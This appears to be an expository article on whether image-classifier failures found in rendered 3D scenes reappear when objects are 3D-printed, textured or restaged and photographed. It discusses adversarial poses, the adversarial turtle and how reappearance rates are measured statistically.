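# Physical fabrication and re-photography as a check on image-classifier failures found in rendered scenes

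## Rendered failures and the ways to rebuild them physically

An image classifier is a program that labels what is in a picture. Researchers test classifiers on photographs and also on renders, which are images that a computer calculates from a 3D model of an object, a camera position, lighting and a background. A search program can go through thousands of renders to find some that the classifier mislabels. To check whether the classifier would also mislabel the real thing, some researchers have 3D-printed the object, printed its surface pattern, or put a real object in the same arrangement, and then taken photographs. The best-known of these experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and used classifiers that have long been superseded. Later experiments have mostly studied object detectors (which also mark where each thing is in the image), robots, and vision-language models, which describe or answer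 questions about an image in words.

### What a classifier outputs and what a renderer takes in

Most of the classifiers in the early experiments were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories such as "school bus" and "tiger cat". For each picture, such a classifier outputs a probability for every category, and these probabilities add up to one. The category with the highest probability is the label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. There is no category for "none of these", so a strange picture still gets a label, sometimes with high confidence.

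A renderer turns a description of a scene into a picture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) write this description as $\phi = \{V, T, B, C, L\}$. $V$ is the set of vertices of the mesh, the net of triangles that gives the object its shape; $T$ is the texture, one or more flat images that the renderer wraps over the mesh to colour it; $B$ is the background image; $C$ is the camera settings; and $L$ is the lights. The object's pose $\mathbf{w}$ consists of six more numbers, three for position and three for rotation.

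With these pieces, finding an error becomes an optimisation problem. Let $R$ be the renderer and $f_t$ the probability that the classifier gives to some wrong label $t$. Alcorn and colleagues look for

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t(R(\mathbf{w}; \phi)),$$

the pose at which the wrong label comes out as probable as possible while shape, texture, background, camera and lights all stay fixed. The simplest method is to draw poses at random and keep the ones that the classifier gets wrong. A more directed method changes each of the pose numbers slightly, renders again, and follows the direction in which $f_t$ rises. There are also differentiable renderers, from which one can calculate that direction without the trial changes, though the one that Alcorn and colleagues tried gave coarser pictures.

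*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a general tool based on the same idea, which uses the 3D graphics program Blender. The user chooses a search method and lists what may vary, such as pose, background, texture, zoom and camera effects. The tool then renders the combinations and records the classifier's predictions.

The main attraction of rendering is control. Whoever sets up the scene knows the correct label in advance and can change the viewing angle without changing the paint or the light. Photograph collections don't offer this control. Alcorn and colleagues point out that ImageNet reflects its photographers' taste in what makes a good picture, so some views hardly occur. Rendering also helps when there is nothing to photograph yet. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) test systems that monitor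 the inside of a car, and the interior may not exist at the design stage.

A mislabeled render counts as a failure only if a person can recognize the object in it. If the camera is so close to a bus that yellow paint fills the frame, it isn't fair to blame the classifier for a wrong answer. Alcorn and colleagues concede that classifying an object from an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task.

### Shortcut or rendering shift

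Inception-v3, the Google classifier that Alcorn and colleagues mainly used, correctly labels a render of the school bus seen from the front. When the bus is flipped onto its roof, the classifier gets the label wrong, although a person would still call it a bus. There are two quite different explanations for this error.

One is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the object that kind of thing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by responding to the grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because its photographs come from the same pool as the training photographs and also show cows on grass. For the bus, the shortcut would be the usual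 viewpoint, with the wheels at the bottom and the roof on top. Larger and newer models still make such errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading associations of this kind for testing vision-language models. A typical error is to describe a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

The other explanation is rendering shift. The classifier learned from photographs, and the difference between a render and a photograph can by itself change the output, whatever the object. *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024), which uses the common name "domain gap", attributes it to unrealistic materials, physically incorrect light and the way objects are placed in the scene, among other things. If rendering shift caused the error, the classifier would correctly label a photograph of a real overturned bus, and the search would have found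 a weakness in the graphics.

The upright render is a weak control for this, even though it has the same mesh, paint and lights and the classifier labels it correctly. Turning the bus over exposes the underside, and whoever made the 3D model may have put little work into a surface that buyers rarely look at. The effects of rendering and pose can also add up. Rendering shift may be too small to change the label while the bus is upright and the right label leads by a wide margin, but large enough to change it once the odd pose has removed most of that margin. As a precaution, Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best, which Inception-v3 recognised with confidence at ordinary views and which people could mistake for photographs. That removes bad models, but it doesn't check the disputed renders, which show the objects at unusual poses.

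Doubts about graphics are older than these experiments. *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* (Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulator as a system with adjustable inputs, in which any departure from reality in the inputs or the calculation affects the picture, then the vision program's output, and then the experimenter's conclusion. How much this matters depends on the conclusion. On that view, "this classifier gets some overturned buses wrong" can be reliable even with fairly crude graphics, while a claim about the exact share of poses that cause errors needs much better ones. The paper also records a complaint opposite to the usual worry, that synthetic images are too easy because their simplifications happen to suit vision programs. So rendering shift could hide failures as well as create them.

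Renders and photographs can differ in ways too small to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the traces that processing steps and cameras leave in an image: JPEG compression, sharpening, the camera model and the focal length. In one experiment, the ImageNet training photographs were recompressed so that each category tended to have its own compression setting, with the strength of this link varied. The stronger the link, the more an image's compression interfered with recognising its content. The paper counts this as shortcut learning, since such links also occur in real collections (photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land). A render is made without a physical lens or sensor, so its traces will be missing or different. These training experiments used only photographs, so extending the finding to renders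 is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

If classifiers rely on camera traces, that reliance may be why they misclassify renders, and the two explanations are less separate than they first look. A physical test can show which causes of failure remain in a photograph, as the pose of the bus does, and which disappear when a real camera takes the picture.

Some newer renderers start from photographs. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the older options as real captures, each limited to a single angle, distance and light, and simulators, which allow any angle but correspond to no particular real place. Their method uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of small coloured blobs to many photographs of a real scene so that a computer can render it from new positions. This should reduce rendering shift, but they still took matching photographs to check the result.

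### Ordinary objects and optimised objects

Rendered failures come in two kinds, and the difference lies in which inputs of the renderer the search may alter.

The search changed only the pose of the bus, though it could also have changed the lights, the distance or the background. The object was still an ordinary bus in unusual conditions. This kind of search has few numbers to adjust, and a failure it finds could also occur without anyone intending it, since buses do overturn.

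The alternative is to hold the range of conditions fixed and alter the object, changing its texture $T$ or its shape $V$ until the classifier fails. A texture image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, so the search can often find a pattern that leaves the object clearly recognisable to a person but pushes the classifier towards a particular wrong label. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) picked the wrong labels at random and optimised each texture for its average effect over many views, so that it would not depend on a single camera angle. Others have altered the mesh. *SABER* (2025) mentions both approaches in its short history of the field, along with the later move to camouflage patterns for whole vehicles.

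An optimised texture of this sort exists only because someone computed it. Athalye and colleagues did so with full access to the classifier's calculations. A failure on an optimised object is therefore relevant mainly to deliberate attacks, while a failure on an ordinary object is relevant to accidents. Real buses already exist, so the open question is whether the classifier also fails on a photograph of one in that pose. An optimised object has to be made first, and the effect may be lost in printing and photography, because printers change colours and cameras add noise.

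The word "adversarial" is used on both sides of this distinction. It is the usual word for optimised textures, and Alcorn and colleagues also call their failures "adversarial poses", although they left every object's surface and shape unchanged. Leclerc and colleagues' renders of mugs and teapots with elephant and zebra skins are a borderline case. The surface is wrong for the object, but nobody optimised it against the classifier, so these renders are closer to the overturned bus than to an optimised texture.

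### Printing the object, printing the surface, restaging the scene

A full-colour 3D printer can produce an object and its texture together, from the same files that the renderer used. This suits an optimised texture that has to work from every side of a curved body, such as the turtle that Athalye and colleagues printed. It also suits an optimised shape, which nobody can buy. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) mentions researchers who optimised the shape of obstacles and 3D-printed them to interfere with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Printing is a poor choice for an ordinary object under unusual conditions, because the real object is available and a print would differ from it in material and colour. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied even from one print to the next, so they included printing errors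 among the variations over which they optimised the texture. They also photographed the same objects printed with their ordinary textures, as controls to show whether printing alone causes errors.

Researchers usually print only the surface when an optimised pattern is meant for an object that is too large to print or already exists. A patch is a flat printed pattern fixed to a real object or placed near it. It has to keep working after it is printed and photographed, and as the angle, distance and light change. Flat patches work poorly when the camera moves round the object or the object bends, and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives this as the reason work shifted towards textures that cover a whole 3D surface, such as a car body.

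Such a surface wrap can also be tested on a scale model. For *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), the researchers stuck printed textures onto a 1:20 model car and filmed it on a rotating platform with a fixed camera. Some rival methods colour each triangle of the mesh independently, and the researchers could reproduce those textures only by printing rendered images of them. Simple shapes avoid some of this difficulty. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which aims to mislead the program that steers a robot arm, used optimised textures on a real cube and cylinder, both of which unroll into a flat sheet without stretching. Even there, lighting, shadows and print quality differed from the simulation.

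In restaging, the experimenter arranges an unaltered real object, a camera and lights as they were in the render, and takes a photograph. This method is used for ordinary objects under unusual conditions. 3D printing makes the object from a digital model, whereas restaging needs a digital model of an object that the experimenter can obtain. Leclerc and colleagues therefore chose household objects that already had 3D models, scanned some others, and worked in a studio room that they also had a model of. Sorokin and Friedl used a real car, volunteers whose height and weight matched those of the rendered drivers, and a doll in place of the baby.

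Some rendered poses are impractical to rebuild physically. Few laboratories will turn a real school bus upside down, and using a toy bus would raise the question of whether "toy" is the better label. Alcorn and colleagues instead started with photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, then rotated their 3D models until each render matched its photograph.

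## What counts as a failure reappearing, and how the rate is measured

A rendered failure "reappearing" in a matching photograph can mean that the classifier gives the photograph the same wrong label as the render, or only that it gives the photograph some wrong label. A looser definition compares error rates instead of individual pictures, and counts the failure as reappearing if the classifier gets about the same share of photographs wrong as of renders over a range of views.

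Different ways of counting reappearing failures can give very different rates. Suppose a teapot is rendered from 50 viewpoints and then photographed from the same 50. The classifier mislabels 20 of the renders, all as "pitcher". Of the 20 matching photographs, it labels 8 as "pitcher", 6 as "vase", and 6 correctly. It also mislabels 6 photographs whose renders it had labelled correctly.

| | Photograph wrong | Photograph right | Total |
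|---|---|---|---|
| Render wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Render right | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The reappearance rate is 40% (8 of 20 failures) if the photograph must get the same wrong label as the render, and 70% (14 of 20) if any wrong label counts. The overall error rate is 40% for both renders and photographs, but this is weaker evidence that failures reappear, because the totals would be the same if all 20 misclassified photographs came from viewpoints where the render was classified correctly.

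Whether a failure must reappear with the same wrong label or with any wrong label depends on the kind of failure. Someone who optimises a surface to produce one particular wrong label will want to know how often that label appears. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes stickers that made Inception-v3 label a coffee mug "cash machine" at 10 of 14 combinations of distance and angle, or 71.4%. At the other four the top label was "pitcher", so the rate for any wrong label was 100%. Other attacks don't target a particular label. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches for the edges of traffic signs that lower the classifier's score for the correct sign, so any wrong label is a success. Any wrong label also counts for ordinary objects in odd poses, since nobody chose a label to produce.

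Comparing error rates is mostly a fallback for experiments that have no matched pairs. Matched pairs require exact viewpoints, and reproducing 50 of them is much harder than walking round an object with a camera.

### The formulas in use

For optimised objects, Athalye and colleagues measure what they call adversariality, the share of views that the classifier gives the wrong label chosen by the object's maker:

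$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[C(t(x'), y_{adv})\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the object's optimised texture, $t$ is one set of viewing conditions drawn from a range $T$, and $t(x')$ is the resulting picture. $C$ is 1 if the classifier gives that picture the chosen label $y_{adv}$, and 0 otherwise. One calculates adversariality separately for renders and photographs, then compares the two.

The comparison is fair only if $T$ is the same for the renders and the photographs. The simulation drew rotation, distance and background at random. For the photographs, Athalye and colleagues walked around the printed objects and moved them up and down, and they do not call these viewpoints random. If people tend to photograph things from easy or hard angles, the two rates will differ even with perfect graphics.

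A measure that does use pairs comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, who altered ordinary photographs slightly so that a classifier got them wrong, then printed and photographed them. Their "destruction rate" is the share of these errors that the process removes. With $P$ for printing and photographing, and $C$ now equal to 1 if the classifier gives the correct label, it is

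$$D = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\bigl[1 - C(X^k_{adv})\bigr]\,C\bigl(P(X^k_{adv})\bigr)}{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\bigl[1 - C(X^k_{adv})\bigr]}$$

The denominator counts the images the classifier got right before the alteration ($X^k$) and wrong after it ($X^k_{adv}$). The numerator counts those it got right again in the photograph. So $1 - D$ is the share still wrong, which is a reappearance rate in the "any wrong label" sense. These images were flat pictures, not renders of 3D scenes, but the formula works equally well with a render in place of the altered image.

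Leclerc and colleagues use three figures for restaged scenes, all of which can be calculated from a table like the teapot's. The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both pictures right or both wrong, here (14 + 24)/50, or 76%. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly labelled renders whose photographs are also labelled correctly, 24/30 or 80%. The negative predictive value is the share of wrongly labelled renders whose photographs are also labelled wrongly, 14/20 or 70%.

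The names come from medicine, where a positive test usually means that something is wrong with the patient. Leclerc and colleagues instead use "positive" for a render that the classifier labels correctly, so their *negative* predictive value is the reappearance rate.

The agreement rate can hide a lower reappearance rate. Leclerc and colleagues restaged five failing and five correct renders of each object, so the agreement rate is the average of the reappearance rate and the share of correct renders that stayed correct when restaged. An agreement rate of 85% could come from 85% on both, or from 75% on the first and 95% on the second.

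### What to compare the rate with

The teapot's 70% reappearance rate is informative only when compared with the failure rate among photographs whose renders were classified correctly. The classifier got 6 of 30 such photographs wrong, or 20%, so failures in the teapot's renders help predict failures in its photographs.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 90% of an object's renders and 90% of its photographs, and the two sets of errors are independent. The reappearance rate is then 90%, and the agreement rate is also high, at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. But the renders don't help predict which views will fail in photographs, because the photographs also fail 90% of the time when the render of the same view is labelled correctly.

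One can correct the agreement rate for this. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed doing so to compare the errors of people and image classifiers, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

$p_{obs}$ is the observed agreement, and $p_{exp}$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of errors were unrelated. For the difficult object, both are 82%, so kappa is 0. For the teapot, $p_{exp}$ is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5.

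Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the two error rates are equal, a kappa of 0.5 can be read as if each photograph copied the outcome of its render with probability 0.5 and otherwise failed at random at the usual rate. A photograph of a failed render would then fail with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which matches the table.

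When the error rates differ, kappa depends on both copying and the difference in difficulty. Klein and colleagues recommend avoiding this by choosing test cases so that the reference (in their field, the human observers) is right on half of them. The five-and-five design of Leclerc and colleagues happens to do this for the renders. The agreement expected by chance is then 50% however often the photographs fail, so an agreement rate of 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.7.

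Kappa is uninformative when the failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. If every render fails, kappa is 0 or undefined whatever the photographs show. Optimised textures usually come close to this because they are designed to make every render fail, which leaves few correct renders for comparison. The useful comparison is then with a control print, the same object printed with its ordinary texture.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* has a control of this kind inside its formula:

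$$\frac{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{f(A(c)) = y^* \wedge f(c) = y\}}{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{f(c) = y\}}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's label, $c$ is a photograph of the unaltered object, $A(c)$ is a photograph of the altered object from the same distance and angle, $y$ is the correct label, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. A view counts only if the classifier labels the unaltered object correctly from that view. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies target recognition in radar images, uses the same condition but counts any wrong label as a failure.

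The destruction rate has no such safeguard. It requires the unaltered image to be classified correctly only *before* printing, so if the classifier fails because the photograph is blurred, the attack is counted as having survived. Kurakin and colleagues report the control figures separately. In one series, they kept only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and it misclassified between 4% and 23% of the unaltered ones after they were printed and photographed. For a moderately strong one-step alteration, the failure rate was 85%, against 23% for the matching controls, so the alteration clearly had an effect. For the weakest version of another method, it was 6.9%, against 7.8% for the controls, so probably none of those attacks survived, although the destruction rate of 93% implies that 7% did.

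A control object with its ordinary texture matters less if only the chosen wrong label counts as a failure. In Athalye and colleagues' simulations, the classifier correctly labeled objects with their ordinary textures in 68.8% of random views, so counting any wrong label as a failure gives a rate of about 31% even for these objects. The wrong label chosen for each object, such as "rifle" for a turtle, came up in only 0.01% of those views.

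### How many real failures does rendering find?

The reappearance rate is the share of failures found in renders that also occur in photographs of the fabricated objects. Someone who wants to use rendering as a safety check needs to know the share of real-world failures that rendering would have found, and this can differ greatly from the reappearance rate.

Suppose both predictive values are 85%, and let $r$ be the share of all renders that fail. Photographs then fail in two ways. Some match a failed render, and these make up $0.85r$ of all scenes. Others match a correct render, and these make up $0.15(1 - r)$. The share of real failures that rendering flags is

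$$\frac{0.85\,r}{0.85\,r + 0.15\,(1 - r)}$$

Suppose a photograph fails 85% of the time when its render failed, and 15% of the time when its render was classified correctly. The share of photograph failures that rendering also found then depends on how often renders fail. If half of all renders fail, the share is 0.425/0.5, or 85%. If 10% fail, it is 0.085/0.22, or about 39%. In the second case, 100 of 1,000 renders fail, and so do 85 of their photographs. Another 135 photographs fail among the 900 scenes whose renders were classified correctly. Rendering therefore found 85 of the 220 real failures.

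The cause is the second predictive value, which gets less attention because it concerns renders that were classified correctly. If it were 95% instead of 85%, only 45 of the scenes with correctly classified renders would be misclassified when photographed, and rendering would flag 85 of 130 real failures, or 65%. A test that restages only the failures cannot produce this figure.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 100 of 500 screened patients have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have the disease. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and 5 of them have the disease. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 with the disease, or 91%. A standard correction, which *Adjusting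 for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* credits to Begg and Greenes, assumes that disease is as common in patients without biopsies as in those with biopsies and the same scan result. That gives about 67 patients with the disease among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the scan's detection rate to about 57%.

This is the same calculation as the one for renders, and it has the same weakness. The estimate of 50 missed patients is based on 5 biopsies, and if there had been 3, the corrected figure would be 69%. The paper's title goes on to say that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, meaning ill patients whom the test classed as healthy. In a restaging experiment, the false negatives are the photographs that fail although their renders did not, and a good renderer will produce few of them.

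Predictive values also don't necessarily carry over from one range of scenes to another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the share of real cases that a test catches as a fairly stable property of the test, and the predictive values as changing with how common the disease is. Suppose rendering flags 85% of real failures and passes 85% of the scenes that are really fine, and the experimenter moves from a difficult range of views to a milder one where only 10% of photographs fail. Out of 1,000 scenes, rendering flags 85 of the 100 real failures and 135 of the other 900. The reappearance rate is now 85/220, or 39%, even though the renderer and classifier are the same.

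For this reason *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against taking predictive values from studies that recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. Leclerc and colleagues' even split is less of a problem because they balanced the renders' outcomes, which correspond to the test results, rather than the photographs' outcomes. Their predictive values can apply to the range of scenes from which they took the renders. However, the same ten pairs per object can't be used to estimate the share of real failures flagged, and the reappearance rate shouldn't be expected to hold for much easier scenes.

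### Why the worst renders look worse than they are

A search that keeps the most extreme of thousands of renders will keep some that are extreme partly by luck. When the experimenter tests those again, some of the effect disappears.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain this with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. After every coin has been flipped ten times, any fair coins that landed heads each time have the same record as the rigged ones, but ten more flips would show the difference. They found the same problem in ImageNet-v2, a new test set built to match the original ImageNet. Classifiers scored 11.7 percentage points lower on the new set. Its creators had matched the images by the share of human annotators who accepted each label, estimated from about ten annotators per image. The candidate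 images were worse on average than the originals, so a high score was often due to luck. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

A classifier gives the same render the same label every time, but that label can depend on chance details of the picture. A slightly different angle, a shinier patch of paint or a shadow in another place could have changed the label, and a photograph changes all of these details at once.

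An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an object has 1,000 poses. In 100 of them the classifier has a real weakness and fails 80% of the time, with the outcome depending on the details. In the other 900 it is sound and fails 5% of the time. The search will find about 80 failures at the weak poses and 45 at the sound ones. When these 125 poses are photographed, the classifier fails about 64 times at the weak poses and twice at the sound ones, so the reappearance rate is 53%. The example assumes no rendering shift, so the rate is below 100% only because the photographs are a second draw from the same failure probabilities.

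The 53% alone doesn't show that the graphics are at fault. An easy check is to render each chosen pose again with small random changes before taking any photographs. If only half of the failures reappear in the new renders, photographs can't be expected to do much better.

Choosing cases by the classifier's confidence doesn't reliably help either. Kurakin and colleagues tested each of their methods on randomly chosen images and on images preselected because the altered version fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. The preselected errors survived photography more often with the one-step method, but less often in all eight comparisons that used methods that build up an alteration over many small steps. In one of these eight, the destruction rate rose from 40% to 60%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such methods often reach high confidence through fine adjustments to exact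 pixels, which printing and photographing the image destroy.

### How many photographs, and of how many objects

Even without selection, a rate from a limited number of photographs is uncertain. Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of their printed turtle, and the classifier gave 82 of them the chosen wrong label. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson method, one common choice, gives

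$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $\hat p$ = 0.82, $n$ = 100 and $z$ = 1.96. The result is roughly 73% to 88%. For an object with only five restaged failures, of which four reappear, the same formula gives 38% to 96%. Rates for single objects in a five-and-five design are therefore close to anecdotes, and only the pooled figure is worth much.

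Kappa is no more precise. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a random sample of pairs from the data, the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculate kappa each time. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

The larger problem is that all of these intervals treat each photograph as an independent trial. The range of 73% to 88% applies to further photographs of the same turtle taken in the same way, not to the next object someone might print.

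In simulation, Athalye and colleagues optimised 200 textures, for ten 3D models with 20 target labels each, and tested every texture in 100 random poses. The mean adversariality was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points between textures. If all the textures had been equally adversarial, the random choice of poses alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so nearly all of the variation comes from differences between the textured objects.

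One can turn this into an effective sample size. If $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between textures, then $n$ pictures of one texture are worth about

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

pictures of different ones. The simulated figures put $\rho$ at about one third, and 100 photographs of one object would then be worth about three photographs of three different objects, as evidence about optimised objects in general. Printed objects might vary less than simulated ones, or more, but it would take a very different $\rho$ to make 100 photographs of a single turtle into a large sample. It follows that printing a tenth object usually adds more than taking another hundred photographs of the first, and that a bootstrap should draw whole objects, each with all its photographs, instead of single pictures.

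## 3D-printed objects, from the adversarial turtle onwards

In a 2017 workshop paper, Athalye and colleagues described a 3D-printed turtle that Inception-v3 labels "rifle" from most angles and a 3D-printed baseball that it labels "espresso". People can still recognise both. A fuller account followed in 2018 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### Optimising a texture for many views at once

At the time, the usual way to make a classifier fail on purpose was to adjust the pixels of a single picture. Anyone with access to the classifier's internal calculations can work out how to change each pixel slightly to make a chosen wrong label more probable. The altered picture tends to stop fooling the classifier when the viewing angle or the light changes.

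The method that Athalye and colleagues used for the turtle is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It optimises the average result over many random viewing conditions:

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\bigl[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\bigl[d(t(x'), t(x))\bigr] < \epsilon$$

As in the formula for adversariality, $t(x')$ is a picture of the altered texture under one set of conditions from the range $T$, and $t(x)$ is the same view with the ordinary texture. $P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the chosen wrong label, and $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the ordinary one.

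Because the optimisation averages the logarithm of the probability across views, raising the probability of "rifle" from 1% to 2% in one view adds as much to the average as raising it from 50% to 100% in another. This favours improving the views where the attack is failing badly, which helps to produce an object that is classified as a rifle from most sides.

A hard limit on visible change is awkward to enforce, so Athalye and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

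$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Bigl[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\Bigr]$$

LAB represents colours as three numbers, chosen so that equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The penalty compares the two renders, not the two texture files, so a change counts only as far as a viewer would see it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily visible changes are penalised. For each object and wrong label in their simulations, they tried four values of $\lambda$. Among the textures that kept an adversariality of about 90% over 100 new random renders, they used the one with the smallest $\lambda$.

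To improve the texture, the optimisation must know how each texture pixel affects the classifier's output, and the renderer stands between the two. Athalye and colleagues avoided the need for a special renderer with a simple observation. Once the pose and the light are fixed, every pixel of the picture shows either a spot on the texture or the background. Its colour is a weighted sum of a few texture pixels, plus a constant. The whole render is then

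$$t(x) = Mx + b.$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ corresponds to one pixel of the picture. If that pixel shows a spot halfway between two texture pixels, its row has 0.5 in the columns for those two and zeros elsewhere. If the pixel shows background, its row is all zeros and $b$ holds the background colour. An ordinary renderer already calculates which spot of the texture each pixel shows, so Athalye and colleagues only had to modify one to output it.

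Let $g$ list how each pixel of the picture should change to make "rifle" more probable. The matching change to the texture is $M^{\top}g$, which passes each pixel's change back to the texture pixels that coloured it. $M$ and $b$ differ for every pose and are slow to recalculate, so up to 80% of the 40 renders averaged in each step could be reused from the step before, leaving at least eight new poses.

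### What the range of conditions includes

The width of the range $T$ limits how robust the texture is. Athalye and colleagues added variations in light, camera noise and printed colour to the range they used in simulation for the objects they meant to print. Colours run from 0 to 1 in each of the red, green and blue channels.

| Condition | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
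| Shift sideways or up and down | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Rotation | any | any |
| Background | solid colour, 0.1 to 1.0 per channel | solid colour, 0.1 to 1.0 per channel |
| Light added or removed | none listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Light multiplied | none listed | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Colour error added, per channel | none listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Colour error multiplied, per channel | none listed | 0.7 to 1.3 |
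| Noise (standard deviation) | none listed | 0 to 0.1 |

The colour ranges are wide. With the two multipliers alone, a red value of 0.4 in the texture file could reach the classifier as anything from 0.14 to the maximum of 1. Some of this range is needed to cover printing errors in colour, which Athalye and colleagues found were large even in good commercial 3D prints. They preferred a texture that tolerates these errors to one corrected for a particular printer.

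The range of distances is narrow by comparison. Moving the camera from 2.5 to 3.0 makes the object about a sixth smaller in the picture, so a photograph from across the room falls well outside the range. The simulated backgrounds are single colours. EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside $T$, although an object may still work there. Widening $T$ generally requires a texture that differs more visibly from the original, and if $T$ is too wide, no texture works at all.

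### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation, where 200 textures for ten 3D models (a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi) had a mean adversariality of 83.4%. They then picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random as the wrong labels for the two objects to be printed. They optimised a texture for each object, had the objects printed in colour, and took 100 photographs of each.

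| | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 simulated textures (mean) | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 correctly labelled the control prints in every photograph, though the paper gives the number of these photographs only as "a large number". The printed material and the photography alone therefore can't account for the errors. The controls matter most for the baseball, because Inception-v3 gave 31 of its photographs a wrong label that wasn't the attack's target.

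Those other wrong labels were mostly close to the target category, so the texture had usually moved the classifier in the intended direction. After "rifle", the most frequent labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". The classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". If any wrong label counts as a failure, the turtle fails in 98% of the photographs and the baseball in 90%.

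### Comparing the prints with the simulation

The paper does not support the conclusion that printing barely lowered the turtle's score, because it gives no simulated score for either of the two printed textures. The simulated figure of 83.4% is an average over other textures, with other target labels and a narrower range of conditions, so it is not a baseline for the printed turtle's 82%.

The target label alone can make a large difference. The workshop paper's sample renders include a turtle optimised to be classified as a jigsaw puzzle, and the classifier assigned that label a probability of at least 83% in all four views. For a second turtle, optimised to be classified as a Bouvier des Flandres (a breed of dog), the target label's probabilities were only 1%, 6%, 21% and 84%. Across the 100 textures in that version, adversariality ranged from 0% to 100%.

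The baseball's 59% is thus hard to interpret. It lies about 1.1 standard deviations below the simulated mean, which is unremarkable in a set with a long tail of weak textures. Perhaps "espresso" was a hard label to reach from a baseball and the texture was already mediocre in simulation, or perhaps the texture was excellent in simulation and lost 30 percentage points in printing. The 95% Wilson interval is about 49% to 68% for the baseball and 73% to 88% for the turtle, so the difference between the two objects is probably real, but its cause is unknown. Running the baseball's texture through the same 100 random renders as the others would have shown how much was lost in printing.

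Athalye and colleagues describe selecting textures that stayed about 90% adversarial in new renders, but only for their simulated objects. If they applied the same rule to the printed textures, printing and photography lowered the adversarial rate by roughly 8 percentage points for the turtle and roughly 30 for the baseball.

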